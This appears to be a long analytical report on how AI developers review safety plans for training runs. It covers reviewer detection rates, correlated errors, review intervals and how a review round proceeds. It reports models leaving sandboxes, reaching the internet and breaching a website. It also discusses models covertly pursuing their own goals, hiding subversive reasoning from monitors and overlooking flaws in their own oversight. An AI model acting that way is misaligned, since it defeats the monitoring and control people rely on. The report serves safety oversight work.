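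A reasonable guess is that one capable reader without a checklist finds 30% to 50% of the serious errors in a plan, and a well-organised inspection perhaps 60%. If so, the 50% used in the break-even example is reasonable for a careful review but optimistic for a quick one. These estimates could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

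Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84%. Independence here means that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than any other for the second to find.

Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. Two reviewers together catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% of all errors. A third such reviewer raises the total to about 83%, which is slightly less than the simple calculation gave for two.

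Dependence is the tendency of reviewers to miss the same errors. The two reviewers in this example never spoke to each other or copied each other's work. They are dependent only because the same errors are hard for both of them. About 98% of the errors that get past both reviewers are hard ones.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that people working separately make independent errors, though they studied programmers rather than reviewers. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking a majority vote. This method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether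 to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program then had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

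About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The points are in line if that angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out 180 degrees. Nothing in the specification misled them. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. The one with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

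The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Supporters of the voting method criticized the work. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether the versions failed independently and had never concluded that the method was useless. A second version can still catch many of the first one's failures, but fewer than the multiplication suggests.

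Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause shared failures. Similarly, giving the second reviewer of a training plan a different office and different software is unlikely to help much if both reviewers learned the same methods from the same people.

Medical imaging has the longest experience with second readers. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every X-ray, and a third person or a discussion settles disagreements. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled the trials and estimated that this arrangement finds 2% to 15% more cancers than a single reader and recalls slightly fewer women for further tests.

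If a single reader finds 80% of cancers, a gain of that size brings the total to between 82% and 92%. Two readers whose misses were independent would find 96%. Some of the shortfall may come from discussions in which the reader who was right loses the argument, and the rest probably comes from cancers that are hard for anyone to see. Radiologists read thousands of similar images a year and eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. Plan reviewers have neither advantage, so they should not expect a second reading to work better for them.

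### Checkers who have seen the answer

Nuclear engineers have had to quantify dependence because a power station may rely on one operator to catch another's mistake. Their best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For each of five levels of dependence, THERP has a formula for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed, based on N, the chance that the second person would fail if working alone.

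The table applies the formulas to two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Share of errors the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 40% | 84% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 43% | 83% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 49% | 81% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 70% | 72% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 60% |

In the example with easy and hard errors, the second reviewer misses 62.5% of the errors the first one missed, even though the two work entirely separately. That rate falls between moderate and high dependence.

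A checker who has seen the first reviewer's answer is less able to catch errors than a fresh reader. The checker starts from the same view of the problem and has some reason to believe the answer is right, especially if a respected colleague gave it. High dependence seems a sensible default here. Under that assumption, the checker catches only 30% of the errors the first reviewer missed, compared with 60% for a fresh reader.

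Dependence multiplies the chance that two people miss the same error, and it does so most when both are very reliable. If each would miss one error in 100 when working alone, two independent people would both miss about one in 10,000. With high dependence, they would both miss about one in 200. This last figure is rough because the formulas rest on expert judgement, not measured frequencies. Even so, anyone whose safety case relies on the one-in-10,000 figure should have to explain why the two people would not make the same mistake.

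A plan contains its author's account of what could go wrong. A reviewer who reads that account first will tend to check whether each listed danger has a safeguard, and may never think of a danger missing from the list.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake, can help a developer estimate how many errors remain after a review. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. In a review, two reviewers' lists of flaws take the place of the two catches.

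Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, which suggests that B finds about half of all flaws. If so, B's 10 flaws are about half of the total, and the plan contains about 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

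With numbers this small, the estimate is unreliable. An overlap of 5 flaws would have given an estimate of 7 remaining, and an overlap of 7 would have given about 2. Someone also has to decide whether two reviewers who describe a problem differently have found the same flaw, and to remove the false alarms before counting.

Shared blind spots cause a more serious problem, because they make the estimate too low. Take the 100 errors from the earlier example, half easy and half hard. Each reviewer finds 60 of them, and on average about 45 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the reviewers have found 75, so they would conclude that 5 remain when the true number is 25. Most of the overlap consists of easy errors, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are. The estimate would also leave out any errors that neither reviewer could recognise.

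The estimate is also too low if the reviewers compare notes before they finish their lists, since this increases the overlap. It can be too high if they are good at finding different kinds of errors. A security engineer and a specialist in training methods might share hardly any findings even if together they had found nearly every error.

When two reviewers have similar backgrounds, it seems best to treat the estimate of remaining errors as a minimum. An estimate of ten serious errors is a good reason to stop and look again, but an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

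### AI models as reviewers

A developer can now have an AI model read a plan cheaply and in minutes. When OpenAI ran its automated search for graded reasoning, it was looking for one known problem, which is a different task from finding an unknown flaw in an argument.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to find errors in 83 published scientific papers. The papers contained 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error, although some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. Across eight runs on the same papers, the models rarely found the same errors again.

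Models have improved so much since early 2025 that 21% is almost certainly too low for a current one. False alarms may still be a problem. If only one report in 16 is correct, a human reviewer has to reject 15 wrong ones to find it, and may grow so used to rejecting them that they dismiss the correct one too. A company that wants to rely on a model's reviews should measure both rates for that model on documents like its own plans, and measure them again when it changes models.

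The low cost of language models has also revived the idea that Knight and Leveson tested. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how people have begun to use models to generate many versions of a program. A model could just as easily generate twenty reviews of one plan. Repeating a review helps catch errors that the model finds only some of the time, but not errors that it cannot detect at all. If each run has a 30% chance of finding an error, and the runs are otherwise independent, ten runs have a 97% chance of finding it at least once.

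Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. One plausible reason is that strong models have all learned to answer the easy questions, and the remaining questions are hard for all of them. The test questions mostly had fixed answers, so the 60% figure can't be assumed to apply to reviews of plans. The results still suggest that a developer can't assume two models make independent errors just because different companies built them.

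Dependence is likely to be worst when the same model helps to write a plan and then reviews it, since it may well miss the same things both times. A model that covertly pursued its own goals could also have a reason to overlook flaws in a plan for monitoring it or training its successor, a concern that does not arise with most other documents. For now, models seem most useful as an extra reader alongside people, whose blind spots are probably different, and for specific, repetitive checks, such as whether every claim in a plan has evidence behind it.

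### Getting more out of the same reviewers

The easiest improvement is to have reviewers read separately and write down their findings before they talk. This keeps the first opinion from shaping the others and provides the separate lists required for capture-recapture. It also preserves findings that people would otherwise drop, since software inspectors sometimes note a defect in private and then don't raise it at the group meeting. Meetings are still worth holding because they turn up errors that nobody noticed alone, but someone should make sure every finding on the written lists gets an answer.

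Reviewers can reduce their dependence on the author in a similar way. Before reading the plan's section on risks, each could spend an hour with a short description of the run, listing ways it might go wrong. Any danger that a reviewer lists but the plan omits is worth asking about.

Giving reviewers different tasks can catch more errors than making them independent. The two reviewers described earlier each catch 90% of one half of the errors and 30% of the other. Together they catch 75% of all errors if they are good at the same half and 93% if they are good at different halves, compared with 84% if they were independent.

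Real reviewers will not divide up the errors so neatly, but evidence from software also supports giving reviewers different tasks. Boehm and Basili report that reviews in which people read from assigned perspectives catch about 35% more defects than undirected reviews, with a range of 15% to 50%. They also found that reviews, automated analysis and testing catch different classes of defect. For a training run, one reviewer could read the plan as the on-call engineer who receives an alert at night. Another could trace each safety claim back to its evidence, and a third could test the monitoring system without reading the plan's argument for it.

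Checklists help catch the errors of omission that experts overlook. Fagan's teams built theirs from errors found in earlier inspections, so the lists improved with use. A developer could do the same with its incident reports, starting with the cases of graded reasoning. Because the novices raised false alarms, such lists should be short and an experienced person should judge the results. A list also can't include problems that nobody has met yet, so at least one reviewer should read the plan without the list, or before seeing it.

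The evidence above doesn't show how good a developer's own reviewers are, but the developer could test them by planting errors, as medical journals have done. Someone outside the review team would put several realistic flaws into a copy of a plan, keep a sealed list of them, and count how many the reviewers find. An old plan is safer to use than a current one, because a planted flaw that somebody forgot to remove from a current plan could cause an accident. If the developer does use a current plan, the person with the list has to confirm that every planted flaw is gone before anyone makes a decision about the run.

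One test of this kind gives only a rough estimate of a team's detection rate. If a team finds 6 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 26% to 88%. If it finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. A single developer may need years to plant 100 errors, so developers would do better to share test plans and pool their results.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, since the person planting them can use only flaws that someone has already thought of. Serious flaws that past reviews missed but people found later make better test material, provided the reviewers have not heard about them. The results should not affect anyone's pay or promotion. Fagan insisted that managers should never use inspection results to appraise programmers. Reviewers who expect to be scored would have a reason to report every doubtful point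 as an error, which would raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

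## When, and how often, should reviews take place?

A reviewer can only judge a plan as it stands on the day of the review. A week later, the developer may have given its models new tools, moved work to machines that nobody monitors, or started training a more capable model. The review schedule determines how long such changes go unexamined. Developers can hold reviews at fixed intervals, tie them to growth in computing power or capability, tie them to particular events, or have someone check continuously.

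### Four kinds of schedule

A calendar schedule, such as a review every three months, is good at catching slow drift because the review happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. For example, staff may have widened a model's permissions in small steps, or a monitor may have stopped working after a software update. But a change made the day after a review goes unexamined until the next one, and staff who know the date can tidy up beforehand. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) mention unannounced visits as a remedy, which inspectors already use in nuclear safeguards and drug manufacturing. They also warn that a developer may need time to vet visitors and set up supervised access, so a true surprise would be hard to arrange.

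A growth schedule calls for a review whenever models have become sufficiently bigger or better. The usual measure has been effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Reviews become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. A review after every fourfold increase would then happen about every seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, reviews would happen about every four months without any change to the rule. The schedule misses changes that make a model more dangerous without making it bigger, such as connecting it to the internet or switching off a safeguard.

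Developers can also tie reviews to measured capability, but then someone has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic has had trouble with its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company revised the definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it had been hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Both statements can be true, and acting on a forecast gives reviewers more time. But Anthropic's July policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, so it isn't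 obvious that a forecast would trigger a review.

Under an event schedule, a review takes place when something happens that could invalidate the last one. Charnock and colleagues list a large gain in capability, new tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. OpenAI acted on such a trigger in August 2026, when early tests of its Astra model suggested that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, although it had concluded only that it could not rule out the danger. Waiting for proof would have lowered the risk of a false alarm but delayed the response.

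Reviews triggered by events won't happen if nobody notices the event. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only after an incident at OpenAI prompted it to check its past records. An accident at one developer should therefore probably trigger a review at all the others. Outside reviewers also depend on the company to report most triggers, because these are visible only from inside it.

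Continuous checking can mean software that monitors models or people who monitor the company. OpenAI's monitoring software inspects models' activity as they work, and adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It can catch dangerous behaviour within minutes, but it can't assess whether a training run was a good idea, and it misses workloads that nobody has connected to it.

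Reviewers stationed at an AI developer can examine a change when it happens and check that a repair still works months later. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and American bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500bn in assets. But resident reviewers may grow friendly with the staff or get used to a flaw they see every day. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers based elsewhere periodically check the residents' findings.

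### Calculating the interval

For flaws that arise unnoticed and do steady damage, a short calculation gives the best interval. Suppose that each review costs c and the developer holds one every T years, so that reviews cost c/T per year. New flaws arise at random moments, k of them in an average year, and each does damage at a rate of h per year until a reviewer finds it. A flaw is equally likely to arise at any point between two reviews, so it lasts T/2 on average. The total cost per year is therefore

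c/T + k·h·T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + k·h/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(k·h))

Suppose a review costs $2m, two flaws arise per year, and each undetected flaw does damage at a rate of $50m a year. The best interval between reviews, T, is then 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Reviews and flaws each cost $10m a year, since the two costs are always equal at the best interval.

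This assumes that the next review always finds the flaw. If each review finds it with probability d, the flaw survives an average of 1/d − 1 further intervals after the first review, so its expected lifetime is T(1/d − 1/2). The best interval becomes

T = √(c/(k·h·(1/d − 1/2)))

If reviewers catch half the flaws each time, a flaw lasts 1.5 intervals on average instead of 0.5, and the best interval falls to about six weeks. The table gives the combined yearly cost of reviews and undetected flaws in the example.

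| Time between reviews | Yearly cost if each review finds every flaw | Yearly cost if each review finds half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $28m | $37m |
| 6 weeks | $23m | $35m |
| 10 weeks | $20m | $39m |
| 3 months | $21m | $46m |
| 6 months | $29m | $79m |
| 1 year | $52m | $152m |

Rough estimates are good enough. Because of the square root, a developer that underestimates h by a factor of four makes the interval only twice as long as it should be, which raises the total cost by just 25%. The large losses come from very long intervals, especially if reviewers miss a lot.

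The second formula is still somewhat optimistic because it treats each review as a fresh chance to find the flaw. With the earlier mix of easy and hard errors, reviews every six weeks would leave the easy ones in place for less than four weeks on average and the hard ones for about 17. A given team may also be unable to find some flaws, however often it looks. More frequent reviews would not reduce the damage from those flaws, so the remedy is a different kind of reviewer.

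By the same reasoning, surprise visits let flaws last longer. If reviewers come at completely random times, once every T years on average, a flaw lasts T on average instead of the T/2 expected with evenly spaced reviews, because flaws are more likely to arise during the long gaps. Holding one review on a random day in each quarter raises the average life of a flaw by only a sixth, from about 6.5 weeks to 7.6, if every review finds every flaw. That increase seems acceptable if staff would otherwise prepare for the visit.

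### When a review has to come first

The formula works only if damage builds up gradually. Suppose a new training run has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that does $1bn of damage on its first day. With reviews every ten weeks, the chance that one falls on that day is about 1 in 73. Weekly reviews would raise the chance to 1 in 7 but cost more than $100m a year. A gate puts a single review just before the run starts. With the detection rate and costs from the break-even example, that review would be worth about $12m on average.

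Steps that a developer can't undo need a review beforehand, regardless of the regular schedule. If a company publishes a model's weights, for instance, other people will have copies within minutes and nobody can recall them. A review may also be warranted before a model first gets access to the internet, or before a training run much larger than the last. Governments can add review points of their own, such as the thirty-day US review window.

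But a gate only covers steps that somebody has listed in advance. The July 2026 incident happened during an internal evaluation, with no new deployment for a gate to stop. It also moved too fast for any scheduled review to catch. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

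This was an easy test, since OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident. A live case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The monitors caught the problem quickly, but only after the safeguard had failed, and even 15 minutes may be too long for a step where the first failure could be catastrophic.

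### The cost of looking often

Every additional review is another chance to hold up a sound plan. If each review has a 5% false alarm rate and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% over 12 reviews (1 − 0.95¹²) and 71% over 24.

False alarms also lengthen the best interval, because c, the cost of each review, should include their average cost. If a false alarm costs $50m, as in the break-even example, a 5% rate adds $2.5m to the $2m cost of each review. The best interval then rises from ten weeks to about sixteen if reviewers catch everything, and from six weeks to about nine if they catch half.

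For a developer, making false alarms cheaper is usually better than demanding stronger evidence before stopping anything. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 12 reviews, the rate for each would have to be about 0.4%, and reviewers that reluctant to raise an alarm would miss many real flaws. If a two-week hold costs $50m, a false alarm that leads only to a one-hour pause costs about $150,000. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most urgent alerts already favours a quick pause, and the company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A second person could then decide whether the pause should become a long hold. If that person upholds one false alarm in five, only 1% of reviews of sound plans lead to a long hold, and the chance of at least one such hold across 12 reviews falls to 11%.

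Repeated reviews can also lead to the opposite error, approving a flawed plan. Suppose a developer can resubmit a rejected plan with cosmetic changes, and reviewers have a 50% chance of spotting the flaw each time. The plan then has an 88% chance of passing by the third attempt. Reviewers can prevent this by recording their objections and asking for an answer to each before they read the new version.

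### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring board, usually several doctors and at least one statistician, examines the results while the trial is running. Its members can see how patients on the drug are doing compared with the other patients. The company paying for the trial and the doctors treating the patients normally can't, because partial results might influence how they run the trial. After each meeting, the board recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

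Suppose the drug does nothing, and the board declares success at any meeting where the difference between the groups is large enough to arise by chance only 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced meetings, the chance of a false success is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because the board analyzes the earlier data again along with the new at each meeting.

Boards address this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. Under a widely used rule that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a board with five planned meetings would stop for success at the first only if chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 200,000 trials. That threshold rises to just under 1% at the third meeting and about 4% at the last. The overall chance of a false success stays at 5%, and the final test is nearly as easy to pass as it would be without the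 earlier reviews.

A later method, from Gordon Lan and David DeMets, lets the board use up the 5% gradually as data come in, so it can add a meeting without having planned the total number in advance. Strictly, the board should not add a meeting because of the results so far, since looking again whenever results seem promising leads to more false successes.

Boards usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because continuing would expose patients to the danger. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States stopped giving patients two drugs meant to prevent fatal heart rhythms, because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo.

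AI developers can copy the practice of deciding beforehand what evidence would stop a run, and of setting a lower bar for pausing than for continuing. They can also copy the timing of board meetings, which often take place after a set share of the expected deaths or other events has occurred. This is a growth schedule based on how much new evidence there is to review. The statistics are harder to transfer, because a monitoring board asks the same question of accumulating data, while plan reviewers get a changed plan each time and have no single number to compare with a threshold. An error budget makes more sense for automated monitors, since a company can measure how often they raise false alarms.

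### Intervals in company policies

The first company frameworks scheduled tests by growth in compute, and some also by time. Anthropic originally tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests after a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning. By December 2025, nine of the twelve published company policies addressed the timing or frequency of tests, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

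In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of model tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that the extra time had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. This experience with testing models also applies to reviewing plans.

In the table's example, reviews every three months that catch half the flaws cost $46m a year in total. Reviews every six months match that total only if they catch about 75% of flaws, and more thorough reviews would probably cost more. Extra time could make that much difference when a team is rushing, but a company that lengthens its interval ought to measure whether its reviews improve by that amount.

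Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose and how it manages them. Each report describes the company as of a cut-off date no more than 30 days before publication. At the longest permitted interval, a change made just after one cut-off date might not appear in a report for seven months. Anthropic introduced the cut-off in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to work in last-minute changes. That is reasonable if the reports are to be thorough, but the August 2026 report had a cut-off of 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. thezvi remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

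Two rules triggered by events partly fill the gap. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, though staff can already be using the model by the time this analysis is published. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic also reviews whether its decisions to deploy such models internally still seem reasonable, which may improve later decisions but can't prevent the one under review.

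Under OpenAI's policy of November 2026, reviews take place before a model moves from one stage of its life to the next, instead of on set dates. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. These reviews suit sudden harms, but a model may spend months in one stage while engineers change its training, its tools and the systems around it. During that time, OpenAI relies on monitoring and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems. These attempts test the containment well, but they will not reveal, for example, that the company has stopped following its own rule about who answers alerts.

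In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues called for embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with targeted investigations in between after incidents and major changes. Where a permanent presence isn't yet feasible, they recommend a stopgap of periodic reviews with no fixed end date, plus follow-up after important events. They favor continuous evaluation mainly because developers' internal systems change too fast for the findings of an occasional visit to stay true.

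The interval example supports resident teams when undetected flaws are expensive. Suppose a team of six costs $5,000 per person per day, or $7.5m for a year of 250 working days, and finds the average flaw after four weeks. The flaws then cost about $7.7m a year, for a total of roughly $15m, compared with $35m for the best periodic schedule if each review catches half the flaws. But if a flaw does only $1m of damage a year, the total is about $5m with a review every ten months or so and about $8m with the resident team. Charnock and colleagues also accept that periodic reviews may be enough where systems change slowly, though they expect this to be uncommon at frontier developers.

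Events in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how fast frontier AI is moving. In August, OpenAI was tightening security around Astra, then still an upcoming model. By 18 November it had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and had also stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. Anthropic had released a new top model by 9 November, less than four months after the cut-off for its August Risk Report. On 10 November it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its next Risk Report need not appear until February 2027. The separate analyses should cover the new models sooner, but changes to how the company monitors its staff's use of AI could wait for the full report.

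Even quarterly reports would have been slow by this standard, so they are best seen as a way to inform outsiders about more frequent checks. OpenAI's first outside teams are temporary. Apollo Research is to have six people inside the company for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is long enough to examine a training process in some depth, but at the current pace OpenAI may be training a different model by the time the team leaves.

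## How does a review round run, from written plan to decision?

A review round begins when the authors submit a written plan and ends when someone decides whether the plan goes ahead, although new findings can reopen the decision. OpenAI's guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, describe most of such a round. NASA has run comparable rounds for decades, and two of its worst accidents happened after engineers had raised the right concern.

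| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Plan, evidence, known weaknesses | A complete package, or a refusal to start | A deadline forces people to review an unfinished plan |
| First reading | The complete package | A separate list of flaws from each reviewer | Reviewers adopt the authors' view of the dangers |
| Written objections | The lists | Numbered objections, each with what would resolve it | The objections are too vague to need an answer |
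| Reply | The objections | A change, new evidence or a reasoned refusal for each | The authors reword the plan and change nothing else |
| Decision | Plan, objections and replies | Approval, conditional approval or a hold | The people deciding see only a summary |
| Record | The decision and the reasons for it | A signed account, including any dissent | Somebody writes up the reasons afterwards |
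| Reopening | The record and any new findings | Continuation, a pause or a new round | Nobody compares the findings with the plan's assumptions |

Calder, a fictional developer, wants to start six weeks of RL on 22 March to teach a model to maintain large computer networks. A delay would cost it about $3.6m a day, the figure used earlier for a two-week hold.

### Submitting the plan

NASA publishes two lists of criteria for each of its major reviews. Entrance criteria are what a project must have ready before the review can begin, such as a complete set of documents and a plan for dealing with requests from the previous review. They keep reviewers from spending a week on a draft. Success criteria are what the project must show to pass, for example that the design meets its requirements at an acceptable level of risk. They make it harder to lower the standard once everyone has seen the results.

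OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, and treats a full safety case as something to work towards. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the documentation's three parts. One covers training, including how staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks and graders that would reward cheating. Another covers containment, and the third covers monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This is a good stopping condition because it works even if the person on call misses the alert.

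Some of the other requirements could serve as entrance criteria. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. OpenAI also recommends using checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, after analysing the safety of that exercise.

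Calder's plan follows the safety case sketched earlier for OpenAI's RL run, with claims about isolation, monitoring and stopping the run. It adds that the monitor catches at least 90% of escape attempts and that staff can stop the run within 30 minutes. The review coordinator, who doesn't work for the training team, sends the plan back on 1 March because it doesn't define an escape attempt. The team adds a definition, and the review starts two days later.

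This kind of refusal is easy three weeks before a run but very hard the day before. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wrote after leaving that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done both, but a company that will pause for an incident may still be unwilling to postpone a run over missing paperwork.

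### The first reading and the dissenting report

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a member of another team then looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. OpenAI also calls these reports pre-mortems, after an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why.

An assigned dissenter doesn't have to worry about seeming disloyal, since finding fault is the job. But colleagues can dismiss the report for the same reason. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that groups came up with more good solutions to a problem when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Picking someone who already has doubts about the run would probably help. The leader of the run should have no say in the choice.

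A single dissenter will also miss a lot, probably at least half of the serious errors if the earlier estimate is right.

NASA gives this job to a Standing Review Board of experts from outside the project, and largely the same people return for each major review. They remember what the team promised a year earlier and can ask whether it happened. A dissenter who serves only once can't do that, so an AI developer might keep the same two or three reviewers for a family of models.

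NASA has its most critical software re-examined by a separate organisation with its own budget and managers, a process called independent verification and validation. The engineers ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it shouldn't, and how it will respond when conditions go wrong. People who write a training plan naturally concentrate on the first question, although the other two cover most of the danger.

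Calder appoints two dissenters, a security engineer and a researcher who designs model tests. Each reads the plan alone and submits a list of objections before they talk to each other. Together they make 14 objections and mark three as serious.

### Testing stated claims

A dissenter may attack anything in the plan. In September 2026, Apollo Research set out a narrower design, in which the developer states specific safety claims and reviewers try to verify or falsify each one. It is now trying this at OpenAI, under one of the agreements signed that November. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions, as thezvi reports:

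- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

One transcript that clearly shows an attempt would falsify the third claim, but verifying the claim is much harder. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempt, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one session in 1,000 contains one. Across a million sessions, there could still be up to about 1,000 attempts, or 2,000 if the reviewers would recognise only half of the attempts they saw.

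The fourth claim therefore matters for the second and third. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use means much less. Reviewers can't wait for a real case to find out whether the monitors would catch subversion, but they can have a model carry out a harmless imitation of it.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessment also call for registered safety claims and a scope agreed in advance, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). Registration stops a company from replacing a claim with a weaker one after reviewers find a problem. Registering the standard of proof would also help, because a term like "strong" tests is too vague.

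The main weakness of testing claims is that nobody tests for dangers the claims leave out. None of Apollo's four claims would cover a model that did harm openly because it misunderstood an instruction, or an on-call engineer who lacked permission to stop a run. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) raises a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which ask developers to list the remaining risks. A round probably needs both dissenters to find the missing claims and specialists to test the written ones.

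At Calder, the second method reveals more. The monitor caught 96 of 100 staged escape attempts, above the claimed 90%. But the researcher notices that the engineers who tuned the monitor also wrote the attempts. She asks another team to write 50 new ones, and the monitor catches 38 of them, or 76%. Even allowing for the small sample, the 90% claim is almost certainly false.

### Objections and replies

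An objection is most useful if it identifies the disputed claim, explains what is wrong with it, and states what would settle the matter. "Monitoring seems weak" does none of these. NASA's reviewers file a separate form for each problem they find, often with a suggested fix, and someone has to accept or reject each one. The forms can be tedious, but they stop a project from answering the easy objections and overlooking a harder one.

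The authors can respond to an objection by changing the plan, providing new evidence or explaining why the objection is wrong. They should be free to reject objections, because some will be false alarms and a team that accepts them all will end up with a plan nobody understands. The reviewer then records whether the response resolves the objection. Only the authors should be able to edit the plan, because reviewers who start rewriting it will soon be defending their own work.

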